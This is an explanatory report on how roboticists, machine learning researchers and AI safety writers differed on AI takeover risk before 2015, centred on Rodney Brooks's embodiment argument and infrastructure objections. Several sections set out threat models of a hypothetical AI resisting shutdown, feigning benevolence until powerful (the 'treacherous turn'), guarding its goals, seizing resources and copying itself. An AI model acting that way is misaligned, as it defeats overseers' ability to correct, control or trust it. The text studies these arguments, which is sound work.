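# How roboticists and machine learning researchers differed on AI takeover risk before 2015

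## The three groups and what each meant by takeover

AI takeover is a hypothetical event after which machines, instead of people, decide what happens to humanity. Novelists and film-makers had used the idea for decades before a few scientists and philosophers began to argue in the late 1980s that something like it might happen. Most researchers building robots or learning software at the time disagreed. Nobody could settle the question by experiment before 2015 because machines capable of a takeover did not exist.

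One explanation for the roboticists' doubts is their daily work with motors, batteries and stripped gears, which may well have led them to think that a mind without a body, factories or power stations could not take over anything. Whether that explanation holds depends on who counts as a roboticist and what kind of takeover they doubted. "Takeover" had at least three meanings, and people often responded to one when their opponents had another in mind.

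### Who the groups were

A roboticist is a researcher whose main work is building or studying physical robots. Field robotics makes robots for unprepared outdoor or hazardous places such as mines, disaster sites and battlefields. Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and robots perceive, work with and affect each other. Roboethics, which the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio named in 2002, deals with the ethics of designing, making and using robots. It attracted philosophers and lawyers who had never built robots, but this report groups them with the roboticists because they studied physical robots.

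A machine learning researcher works mainly on systems, with or without a physical body, that improve from data or experience, such as spam filters and speech recognisers. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, a clear example, discussed the dangers of AI with GiveWell, an American charity evaluator. GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), describe an AI community concerned about the risks that advanced systems might pose to society. So not everyone in the profession was relaxed about AI, though risks to society include many besides takeover.

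The AI safety writers were those who argued before 2015 that advanced AI could escape human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Steve Omohundro was a computer scientist who had published on machine learning. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

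AI safety writers are awkward to compare with the other two groups because they are defined by an opinion, while roboticists and machine learning researchers are defined by their jobs. Finding that safety writers worried more than roboticists is therefore uninformative. Comparing roboticists with machine learning researchers can show how occupation related to views on takeover, because neither job commits a person to a particular view.

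Some of the best-known members of those two professions belonged to both. Sebastian Thrun led the Stanford team whose robot car won a desert race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in 2005, and learning algorithms contributed much to the car's success. Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, used teams of soccer-playing robots to study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Andrew Ng and his students taught a model helicopter to fly aerobatics from recordings of an expert pilot. Some years later Ng helped start Google's deep learning project, so he could count as a roboticist in 2006 but not in 2012.

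This report sorts people by their main work at the time they spoke, meaning what they had built and published, and not by what they thought about takeover. Someone with an equal claim to being a roboticist and a machine learning researcher counts as both, and that person's opinion is not evidence of a difference between the two professions. A working roboticist or machine learning researcher who accepted the danger stays in that profession's group, because moving every believer to the safety writers would make the remaining scientists look unanimous merely because of the sorting. Safety writers are people whose main contribution to the subject was the argument itself, which is why Omohundro counts as one despite his earlier career.

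### From *Mind Children* to *Superintelligence*

The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University opened the period in 1988 with *Mind Children*, which forecast that intelligent machines would succeed us as a kind of offspring. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA conference. The essay popularized the word "singularity" for the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called in a *Wired* article for worldwide limits on the most dangerous new technologies, including AI.

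The safety writers' case took its modern form between 2007 and 2014. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. The paper appeared in print in February 2008, in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Bostrom developed related ideas in a 2012 philosophical paper and then in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which stated the argument most fully and brought it to general readers.

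Over the same years, robots and learning systems improved independently of the singularity literature. Roboethics got its name in 2002 and Thrun's self-driving car crossed the desert in 2005, both without any influence from the singularity writers.

### Three pictures of takeover

In a robot uprising, physical robots turn on people, as in the *Terminator* films, where a defence network called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity with armed machines. Scientists who described an uprising in print before 2015 mostly mocked or dismissed the idea. Daniel H. Wilson, who had just finished a robotics doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, published *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*, a comedy, in 2005. The Singularity Institute also dismissed the idea. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) attributed to science fiction the notion that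 AIs would "spontaneously develop primate-like resentment for their low tribal status".

In the first *Terminator*, a soldier from the future explains that the network saw all people as a threat and decided on extermination in a microsecond. It acted more from a calculation about survival than from resentment. That motive is much closer to what the safety writers feared than they tended to admit. The defining feature of an uprising is that robots with bodies do the fighting, whatever the motive.

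Machine succession is a takeover in which machines gradually displace humans as the leading form of intelligence, with or without violence, much as one species displaces another. Moravec welcomed the prospect. Vinge found it disturbing, and wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool "than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". In this comparison, humans lose their importance without a battle or a programming mistake. Vinge expected the change to be fast rather than gradual, but the relation he described between humans and machines fits the idea of succession.

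Loss of control means that a highly capable system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and they can no longer stop it. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010 that human survival requires scarce resources, and that AIs may have other uses for them. For instance, a superintelligent system might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for some purpose of its own. If that purpose did not include keeping people alive, people would probably die, even if the system did not hate them.

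An exchange at a workshop after the March 2008 conference in Memphis shows how much an uprising and a loss of control could differ, even for people in the same room. The roboticist Ron Arkin ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro, who spoke later, picked up the remark and said he was there to say that "even chess robots have the potential to be harmful", according to the transcript he approved for publication (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). Arkin's example of a dangerous machine carried weapons, while the danger of Omohundro's chess robot came entirely from how well it could plan.

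### The safety argument, premise by premise

The argument that *Superintelligence* brought together has several authors and more than fifty years of history. Its parts, in a logical order, are these:

1. A machine that is good enough at designing machines will start an intelligence explosion, a run of self-improvement that quickly leaves human ability behind.
2. A very intelligent system can have almost any final goal, including a pointless one.
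3. Almost any final goal gives a capable system reasons to keep running, to protect that goal from change and to gather resources.
4. The system would have the means, physical as well as mental, to act on those reasons against human opposition.
5. People depend on the same resources, and consist of useful matter themselves.

These claims imply that human extinction is a plausible result of building such a system without first solving the problem of what its goals are. The argument depends on every claim, so a sceptic needs to refute only one.

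The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine able to design a better one, after which "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to the machines, and the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965), begins by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge later credited him with grasping the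 essence of the runaway, but complained that he had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, which gave later sceptics a fair reason to distrust forecasts of this type, though it is little evidence about whether the mechanism is sound. Yudkowsky and colleagues agreed that there was reason to distrust forecasts of timing. They thought the speed of an explosion depended on two opposing effects: each improvement makes the system better at finding more, but the easiest improvements get used up first. They expected the first effect to win, partly because there might already be enough cheap hardware to run many fast copies of the right software when it arrived.

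In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is a mind that cares only about the digits of pi. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which lets him avoid the objection that a truly intelligent being would see such a goal as pointless, or would grasp moral truths and act on them. If perceiving morality takes some further faculty, a system could lack that faculty and still outplan everyone. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which ones engineers will install, though Bostrom adds that a pi-calculating goal would probably be easier to build than a humane one.

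The argument depends mostly on the claim about survival and resources. Omohundro starts with any system that picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether engineers build it from neural networks or theorem provers. Such a system has reason to improve itself, since a better algorithm will help it for the whole of its future. Before it rewrites its own code, it needs a clear statement of what it is trying to achieve. Omohundro here borrows a theorem from economics, which says that an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles burning fuel. A self-improving system would notice such loops and remove them.

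A system that maximises one score has reason to prevent anyone from replacing that score, because with different goals, it would later work against its present ones. It also has reason to avoid destruction and to acquire more space, energy and matter, which help with nearly everything.

Invented numbers can illustrate the part about destruction. Suppose a chess robot's owner wants to switch it off for an overhaul, after which it would play only 100 more games. If the robot resists and succeeds, it plays 1,000. If it resists and fails, the owner scraps it and it plays none. A robot that ranks its options by expected games played should resist whenever its chance of success is above 10%, because resisting then gives it more than 100 expected games. It doesn't need to fear death to make this choice. A weak robot with a 5% chance of success will accept being switched off, while a stronger one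 with the same goal and a 50% chance will resist, so the owner can learn almost nothing about the strong robot from the weak one's good behaviour.

Among the safety writers, Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the moment it stopped pretending the "treacherous turn". He used the idea to answer engineers, who would naturally propose testing such a machine thoroughly before releasing it. His answer leaves it unclear what evidence could ever show that a system is safe.

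Bostrom adopted Omohundro's idea, with several qualifications, under the name of instrumental convergence. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge; people have good reasons to file tax returns, but no drive to do so. He doubted that an agent must remove every inconsistency in its preferences, because one that never expects to meet a bookmaker who could exploit them loses little by being slightly incoherent. For software that can copy itself, he thought, preserving the goal would matter more than keeping any one machine running. He also wrote that the claim about acquiring resources holds most clearly for a superintelligence with mature technology and no rivals, and that agents that cannot easily turn raw matter into useful infrastructure may often find expansion not worthwhile.

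That last qualification matters for roboticists because it concerns the premise about means. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reconstructs the book's reasoning and states the premise explicitly, that the system has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on Earth under its control. In his ten-minute talk, Omohundro gives reasons why a machine would want resources and says it would try to steal them and to copy itself onto other computers. He does not explain how a chess program would gain control of physical resources such as a power station. The argument holds only if software has at least one workable physical route to that control.

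### A robot that cannot fight

A robot uprising requires robots that can fight. An engineer could therefore rule one out for the next fifty years by proving that no robot likely to exist in that time could win a fight with people. The proof could rest on the robots' weaknesses: they would fall over on rubble, run out of battery within an hour, and be easy to disable with a bucket of water.

It would not reduce the risk of loss of control, because none of the premises involves combat. A system could pursue the wrong goal through computer networks, or through people who believed they were working for an ordinary employer, without needing robot soldiers. Succession would also remain possible, at least in its peaceful form, since a species can lose its leading place without violence.

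If the engineer also proved that an AI could not gain dependable control of the physical world by any route, including through human helpers, that would directly challenge the premise about means. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave their own superintelligence "access to pervasive data networks and autonomous robotics" before describing what it might do to the planet, so they evidently considered physical access relevant. A roboticist may easily confuse the claim that robots cannot fight with the claim that a mind without infrastructure cannot act, but only the second is an objection to the safety writers.

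William Uther, an Australian AI researcher, came close to drawing this distinction. He had worked on reinforcement learning and robot soccer, so he belongs with the people who worked in both professions. Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel, a member of the web forum LessWrong, collected answers by email from scientists and other writers to several questions, including how likely self-modifying AI was to cause human extinction (Kruel 2011, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). Uther told him that the problems we were likely to have with AI were "less 'Terminator' and more 'Sorcerer's apprentice'".

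The allusion is to the old story that Disney filmed in *Fantasia* (1940). Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, but he doesn't know the spell to stop it. The broom keeps following his order, without malice, long after he wants it to. Safety researchers later adopted the story as an example of loss of control. In Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More Fantasia Than Terminator*, an interview from after the period, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the broom a much better illustration of the danger than killer robots.

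Uther and the safety writers agreed that "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" was the right comparison for AI risk, but they disagreed about how much harm such an accident would do. Uther worried less about this kind of problem because the AI would not, in general, be trying to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky and his colleagues did not find the absence of malice reassuring, because a powerful enough system could kill people by using up the resources they live on. Uther was thinking of tools that malfunction, and he pointed out that automated weapons had already killed people that way. He also thought that if someone did start up a machine with the goal of destroying humanity, everyone else would destroy it quite quickly.

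The sharpest difference concerns the off switch. Uther said that an off switch was not hard to build in and was, in most cases, a very simple solution to Skynet-style problems. Omohundro had told his audience in Memphis to expect the thought that a misbehaving chess robot could be unplugged, and had replied that the robot would try to stop them. Omohundro (2016) still held this view in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, where he complained that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, while audience members at his early lectures had stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him. He does not record their occupations, so we cannot tell from the story whether roboticists objected more strongly than others.

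Uther gave a better reply than the off switch elsewhere in the same answers. He said most AI researchers were working on AI as a tool that is given a task and tries to work out how to do it. They were building artificial intelligence, "not artificial self-motivation". This bears on Omohundro's starting assumption. The chess robot resists its owner only if it plans over a future that contains the owner, the switch and itself, and treats games lost to a power cut as something to avoid. A program that searches for the best move on the current board does neither, however well it plays. The chess programs of 2012 worked this way. They had no representation of the plug, yet they could beat any living grandmaster.

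## The embodiment argument and Rodney Brooks

Among roboticists, Rodney Brooks made the fullest case against worrying about AI takeover. He joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984 and later directed its AI laboratory. He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and then Rethink Robotics, which made factory robots. Years before he wrote about risk, he was a leading defender of embodiment, the view that intelligence depends on having a body that senses and acts in the world. If working with robots made roboticists doubt takeover, the connection should appear in his writings.

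Brooks had his doubts despite knowing about the singularity and having met the other side of the debate. In September 2007 he gave the keynote at a San Francisco conference hosted by the Singularity Institute, according to *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit* (Lamis 2007).

### Layers instead of maps

The best-known early mobile robots sensed a room, built a model of it, planned a path through the model and then moved. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) complained that these robots needed specially prepared, mostly motionless surroundings and still operated "excruciatingly slowly". One of them, the Stanford Cart, was so slow that shadows shifted during a run and made it lose track of its position.

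At MIT, Brooks tried a design with no central model, which he described in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). He recalled much later that both reviewers had advised against publishing the paper, but the editor printed it anyway. Erann Gat of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) that the design had set off "a firestorm of interest in autonomous robots".

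The design stacks simple behaviours in layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors, and all of them run at once. A higher layer takes control by sending messages that replace a lower layer's commands. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a version in which each message stays in effect for two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds on most of Brooks's robots. If the higher layer stops sending messages, the lower one resumes control almost immediately.

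His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers. The lowest avoided collisions by treating every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, with a strength proportional to 1/d², where d is the distance to the object. If one object is a metre in front of Allen and another is two metres to its left, the nearer one pushes it backwards four times as hard as the farther one pushes it to the right, so it backs away while drifting slightly right. The middle layer picked a random direction every ten seconds or so and added that to the forces, which made Allen wander without hitting things. The top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, correcting its commands when the lower layers had pushed the robot off course.

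The robot Allen worked without a map or a list of objects. The same method ran on a single 256-gate chip in Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that chased moving things without hitting them. It also controlled Genghis, which walked on six legs like an insect.

Brooks drew his physical grounding hypothesis from these small robots. It holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors, and that typed input and output are not enough. He called the hypothesis empirical, meaning that evidence would show whether it was true.

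### Grounding and Moravec's paradox

In 1991 Brooks gave two reasons why a body matters. The first was that researchers find out which problems are real by building a robot, because in a simulation they can assume away its noisy sensors and slipping wheels. The second was that without ongoing contact with the world, as he wrote, "everything is random symbols". The programmers of a traditional AI system know what its symbol for "banana" stands for, but nothing inside the system connects the symbol to bananas.

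The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) defines it as the problem of how an AI system's internal states and outputs could mean something without a person to interpret them. Harnad compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition is made up of more characters the learner can't read.

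*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's proposed solution to the problem. A system first learns from its senses to tell inputs apart and sort them into categories. Those categories give meaning to a basic stock of symbols, which the system can combine to build the rest. If it can recognise horses and stripes, it can learn what a zebra is from a description. Brooks went further and reported that the need for traditional symbols soon faded once he had committed to physical grounding. Harnad's approach might work with a camera and a good learning program, whereas Brooks wanted a complete creature that moves around and deals with the results.

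Robot builders had another reason to think the body mattered. By the 1980s, computers could play good chess but could not cross a cluttered room, which any toddler can do. Moravec pointed out in *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to program a computer to play board games at an adult level but extremely hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox.

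Brooks argued from evolution that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are "all rather simple" once a creature can sense and move. By his chronology, single cells arose about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred the difficulty of sensing and moving from the fact that they took nearly all of that time to evolve. He considered the alternative that symbols were the key invention and AI researchers could start there, but rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own.

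How long evolution took to produce an ability is a poor measure of how hard that ability is to engineer. Language and arithmetic were not goals of natural selection, and computers outdid people at arithmetic from the start. Moravec's paradox is also less reassuring about takeover than it first seems. If abstract reasoning is easier for machines than movement, the first dangerous machine might be a brilliant planner that cannot open a door, much like Omohundro's chess robot. Moravec shared Brooks's respect for perception and movement but still expected machines to surpass people.

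### From embodiment to low risk

Brooks applied these ideas to takeover in November 2014, a few months after *Superintelligence* appeared. He wrote *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) for Rethink Robotics, and the website Robohub republished it. It advised readers to relax, and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Together with his earlier papers, it gives this argument:

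1. A system understands the world only if its concepts connect to the world through sensing and acting.
2. The learning systems of 2014 lack that connection, and have no intentions either.
3. A successfully malevolent AI would need intent, a direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands or other tools that could out-manipulate people, and a deep enough understanding of people to outwit them.
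4. Each of these is very hard to build, and faster computers will not supply them.
5. Malevolent AI is therefore most likely centuries away, and worrying about it now is a waste of time.

Brooks drew his evidence for the gap from his own products. He suggested that the Roomba might have more volition than any other robot. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around rearranged furniture and avoids falling down stairs. When its sensors detect the noise of dirt in the suction system, it circles the spot until the noise dies down. But it cannot tell a person from any other obstacle, and it has no concept of houses.

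Baxter, a two-armed factory robot, was more aware of people. It stopped trying to place a part it was no longer holding, and it stopped and backed off after bumping into someone. But it had no category that included both the person in its way and the person who had trained it.

Brooks did not think deep learning, the method behind recent progress in AI, would close this gap. A network could label pictures of cats without grasping that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It had no goals and could not explain how it knew what it knew. He wrote that nobody was really trying to connect a Roomba to something like Watson, IBM's question-answering system, because the difficulties were enormous and the benefits unclear. Researchers had known about the symbol grounding problem for decades but had made little progress on it. This reassured Brooks, though the computer scientist Bart Selman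 used grounding to argue the opposite.

Brooks based his expectations about the pace of AI on the history of aircraft. People had been flying winged machines for over a century before Russ Tedrake and others at MIT got one to land on a branch, as birds do all the time. Brooks said this required working out the mathematics of stalling wings, and that more computing power alone would not have been enough. He thought each of the four abilities was much harder. With spectacular luck, he thought, the next 30 years might bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard". Robots using it would be useful tools and probably not aware of people in any serious way.

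The argument's structure is stronger than its examples. If takeover requires all four abilities, it can't happen until the last one is developed. To use invented dates, an AI that understood people by 2030 and the physical world by 2040 would still be no threat until 2200 if suitable hands took that long to develop. A critic therefore has to show that the slow abilities are unnecessary, since showing that one ability is arriving quickly does little to weaken the argument.

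The timetable is the weak part of Brooks's argument. He cited an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than amateurs and many people put it 15 to 25 years away. He concluded that nobody knows and everybody guesses, and called the time scale "a completely open question". That is as good a reason to distrust a prediction of centuries as a prediction of 20 years. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, one commenter also expected AI to be far off but argued against complacency, because safety work is more likely to succeed if it starts early.

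### Reasons for calm that do not need a body

Brooks had given other reasons in 2002, while promoting his book *Flesh and Machines*, and none of them depended on embodiment. In Salon's *Flesh, robots and God*, an interviewer who had just watched the killer robot in *Westworld* asked him about the chances of creating monsters. He replied that people would build robots step by step over the next 20 to 40 years, keep the features they liked and put controls on any "uppity robots". He compared a lone genius building a Frankenstein robot to someone building a 747 in a backyard. He also expected people to merge with their technology. Tens of thousands already had cochlear implants connected to their nervous systems, and he expected further implants to make humans more like robots as robots became more intelligent.

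Brooks told Salon that humans are machines made of biomolecules, and that he saw no reason in principle why a machine of silicon and steel could not have emotions or consciousness. But he questioned whether people could build one, saying that no one thinks a raccoon is clever enough to build a robot raccoon, and that perhaps people are not clever enough to build a robot human.

In *Review of Flesh and Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2002), who forecast a singularity, wrote that Brooks agreed computers would match the brain's computing power within a couple of decades. But Brooks thought living things also depended on some undiscovered principle, which he called "the juice", and he accused Kurzweil of neglecting hormones and the body. Kurzweil answered that hormones are easier to model than neurons, and that engineers could give a machine a real or virtual body.

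In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report, *The Singularity* (2008). Brooks's contribution, *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (Brooks 2008), again predicted gradual change. He argued that powerful AI was already evolving in symbiosis with people, so it would not spring from a technological "big bang".

The comparison with a 747 is a fair answer to stories about mad inventors, but large companies build 747s, and one could also build a dangerous AI. Merging with machines would blur the line between humans and machines, but that is no reason to expect machines without human parts to stop improving.

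The best of Brooks's arguments is that machines are built step by step, which is how engineers make most things safe. This works when a fault shows up while the machine is still weak enough to correct, but in Bostrom's treacherous turn it would not show up in time. Bostrom had not yet published that idea in 2002, but Brooks did not address it in his 2014 essay either.

### Does harm need malice?

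The essay's title refers to a threat, but Brooks was writing more narrowly about malevolent AI. His examples were films such as *2001* and *Colossus*, in which a computer decides that it knows better than people and starts killing them. People could lose control of an AI that had no malice, and *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of objections and replies on LessWrong, gives this reply to the objection that advanced AI won't be malevolent. A commenter in the discussion of Brooks's essay likewise noted that he had not directly addressed systems that simply do not care about humans.

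Brooks's description of the Roomba shows how easily the two sides could misunderstand each other. A vacuum cleaner that cannot tell a person from a chair leg has no ill intent toward anyone, and Brooks offered it as evidence that evil machines were far off. The safety writers could have used the same example as a warning, since a far more powerful machine would be dangerous if it treated people as obstacles.

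Part of the argument holds even without malice, as the same commenter conceded. To pursue a goal in the real world, a system needs a flexible model of that world and a goal that refers to things in it. No one in 2014 had come close to building such a system. Uther had made a similar point when he distinguished artificial intelligence from artificial self-motivation. Loss of control therefore still requires intent, in the limited sense of steering towards an outcome. The system would also need to understand people if they noticed what was happening and tried to stop it.

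### Does competence need a body?

Oren Etzioni, an American computer scientist, published an early reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots* (1993). He accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robotics was still "neither necessary nor sufficient". Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments with software agents in them would require less money, effort and expertise than experiments with robots.

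Brooks's own terms can describe such agents. In 1991 he called a system *situated* if it deals with the here and now of the world instead of abstract descriptions, and *embodied* if it has a body and gets immediate feedback from its own actions. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, illustrates the difference with a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is neither situated nor embodied. A robot thrown into the air that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning is embodied but not situated. A robot with an expressive face that holds a conversation is situated but not really embodied, because it has no physical interaction with its surroundings. By the same reasoning, a program that reads a company's messages and acts on them would be situated without having a body. Being situated could be enough for it to plan, persuade people and copy itself,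 which are the abilities the safety writers worried about most.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave the safety writers' answer in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), writing that AI does not require embodiment. Neither side could prove its point at the time, because no machine, with or without a body, had anything like general intelligence. Brooks had written in 1991 that the way humans are organised is obviously sufficient for intelligence, but that no one knew whether it was necessary. His robots showed that some useful behaviour does not need a central model, but they could not show that all intelligence needs a body.

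Brooks had cited a 1948 paper in which Alan Turing argued that a machine would need a body for at least some kinds of intelligence. Turing's example was learning languages, which seemed to him to depend too much on "sense organs and locomotion" to be feasible without a body. Large language models (LLMs) later learned languages from text alone.

Brooks has acknowledged that he was among the researchers surprised by LLMs. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks 2025), he wrote that they were more proficient with language than anyone had expected so soon, without the grounding in real-world experience that everyone had thought they would need. The systems also work entirely through typed input and output, which he had dismissed in 1990 as no longer of interest.

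A defender of grounding can still reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models may have gained from it a grounding that they could not have acquired by themselves. Brooks makes a related argument about engineering. In his view, the models did not learn everything from raw data, because the way the text is prepared for them exploits the structure of human writing. Before an LLM learns anything else, it splits text into about 50,000 kinds of fragment and turns each one into a list of numbers, 12,288 of them in the case of GPT-3, an influential early model. Fragments that can replace each other in similar contexts get similar numbers.

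Both points may be right, and they matter for the theory of meaning. But they offer little reassurance about takeover, because a machine that learns about people second-hand can still use that knowledge to deceive them.

### How the forecasts stand in 2026

The abilities that Brooks listed in 2014 have developed at very different speeds, and AI without a body has advanced far faster than his essay led readers to expect. On 1 January 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from ideas already in print. LLMs fitted that prediction, though Brooks admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. In his January 2026 scorecard he praised the rapid improvement of coding assistants, but still described an LLM as producing something that sounds like an answer, and wanted more mechanisms to keep such models boxed in.

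The lizard forecast runs until 2044, and there is no agreed test for a lizard's intentionality. Brooks has since put dates on other animals. He expects an AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He does not expect any robot before 2050 to understand the existence of humans as a six-year-old does. A "no earlier than" forecast is hard to get wrong if its date is late enough.

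Brooks's scale for measuring AI progress is a bigger problem than the dates. In an interview with the writer Martin Ford, he said that nothing yet was "anywhere near as good as an insect", so he did not fear superintelligence any time soon. This assumes that AI has to match insects, then lizards, dogs and people, roughly in the order they evolved. But LLMs can discuss philosophy and write software without being able to do what a cockroach does, so how far robots are from matching insects is weak evidence of how soon a system without a body could outwit someone.

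Brooks has been much more accurate about robot hands. Heinrich Ernst built a computer-controlled arm that stacked blocks at MIT in 1961. More than 60 years later, the usual robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks wrote in 2025 that no one had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Videos of humanlike hands usually show one rehearsed task, and the skill does not carry over to other tasks.

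Brooks blames the lack of a sense of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long. She could still see the matches and move her fingers. Companies such as Tesla and Figure hoped to teach their robots from video, which provides roughly the same information about sight and movement. Speech recognition, image labelling and LLMs could all draw on older technology for recording and transmitting sound, pictures or text. Brooks argues that nothing comparable exists for touch, so robot builders are collecting the wrong data.

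In March 2025 Brooks predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He repeated the prediction in his January 2026 scorecard, though he allowed that dexterity might improve markedly. Suction grippers had already become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles. That summer, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) that he could find no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps. He also knew of none that could reliably help an old person out of bed, or carry a parcel from a van to inside a front door.

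Brooks is judging his own work here, and he has a commercial interest. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors have asked him why anyone would bother with wheels when humanoids are coming. But others see the same gap. In November 2026 Robohub reported that the latest report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, listed embodied AI among the field's most inspiring open grand challenges. Robot taxis are the main exception to slow progress in the physical world, and much of their job is to avoid contact with objects.

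Brooks wrote in 2014 that a malevolent AI would need "dexterous hands and/or other tools". If his argument still gives grounds for calm, it is because a robot in 2026 cannot pick up a match as deftly as a person. But "other tools" leaves a large gap, because a program that could pay or trick a person into picking up the match would not need a robot.

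## The infrastructure argument: hands, repair, power and factories

Brooks's point about dexterous hands is part of a wider objection that software relies on many physical things it does not control. Infrastructure means the physical systems an AI would need to act and survive, including power, chips, factories, repair and something that serves as hands. Before 2015, people who raised the objection rarely said which of these they meant. A good reply to an objection about hands may not answer one about factories, so it helps to split the objection into three claims.

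The *hands claim* is that an AI could not act:

1. Taking over requires changing things in the physical world.
2. Software can do that only through machines under its direct control.
3. The available machines are too clumsy to beat people who resist.
4. So an AI limited to those machines cannot take over.

The *upkeep claim* is that an AI could not survive its own victory:

1. Computers, power stations and robots run out of fuel, wear out and break down.
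2. Only people can keep all of them running.
3. An AI that killed those people, or drove them off, would soon stop too.

The *factory claim* is about the longer run:

1. Repairs use up spare parts, so an AI that wanted to do without people would have to make new chips, motors and generators.
2. Thousands of specialised firms make these things now, and they depend on each other and on skilled workers.
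3. An AI could not take the place of all those firms, or build a substitute without people noticing.
4. So it would go on needing the human economy.

Only the claim about hands would rule out takeover altogether. The claims about upkeep and factories count against machines getting rid of people and carrying on without them. They don't rule out an AI that rules over people and relies on them to run the power stations, as a human dictator does. They also don't rule out an AI that kills everyone and then stops working for lack of maintenance.

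### Robots that get stuck against walls

The cartoonist Randall Munroe made the hands claim from experience in his 2012 essay *Robot Apocalypse*, which answered a reader who had asked how long humanity would last if the robots rose up. Munroe's first job after college was working on robots at NASA, and his undergraduate project was on robot navigation, though he called himself "by no means an expert". He wrote that "robots never, ever work right" and concluded that an uprising would soon end because every machine would either fail or get stuck against a wall.

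He assumed that every existing machine had begun to attack people, with no new technology. Laboratory robots would charge at the door and fall over. The few that got through would turn up hours later in a nearby bathroom, attacking a paper towel dispenser. Factory robots are strong but fixed in place, so people could walk away. Military drones would be dangerous until they ran out of fuel and missiles.

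Cars would do more damage. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year at an average of about 30 miles an hour, or 100 billion hours. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that puts roughly ten million cars on the road at any moment. But the drivers could still steer and pull the parking brake, and parked cars would have no way to find anyone. Munroe expected heavy casualties, but not enough to decide the outcome.

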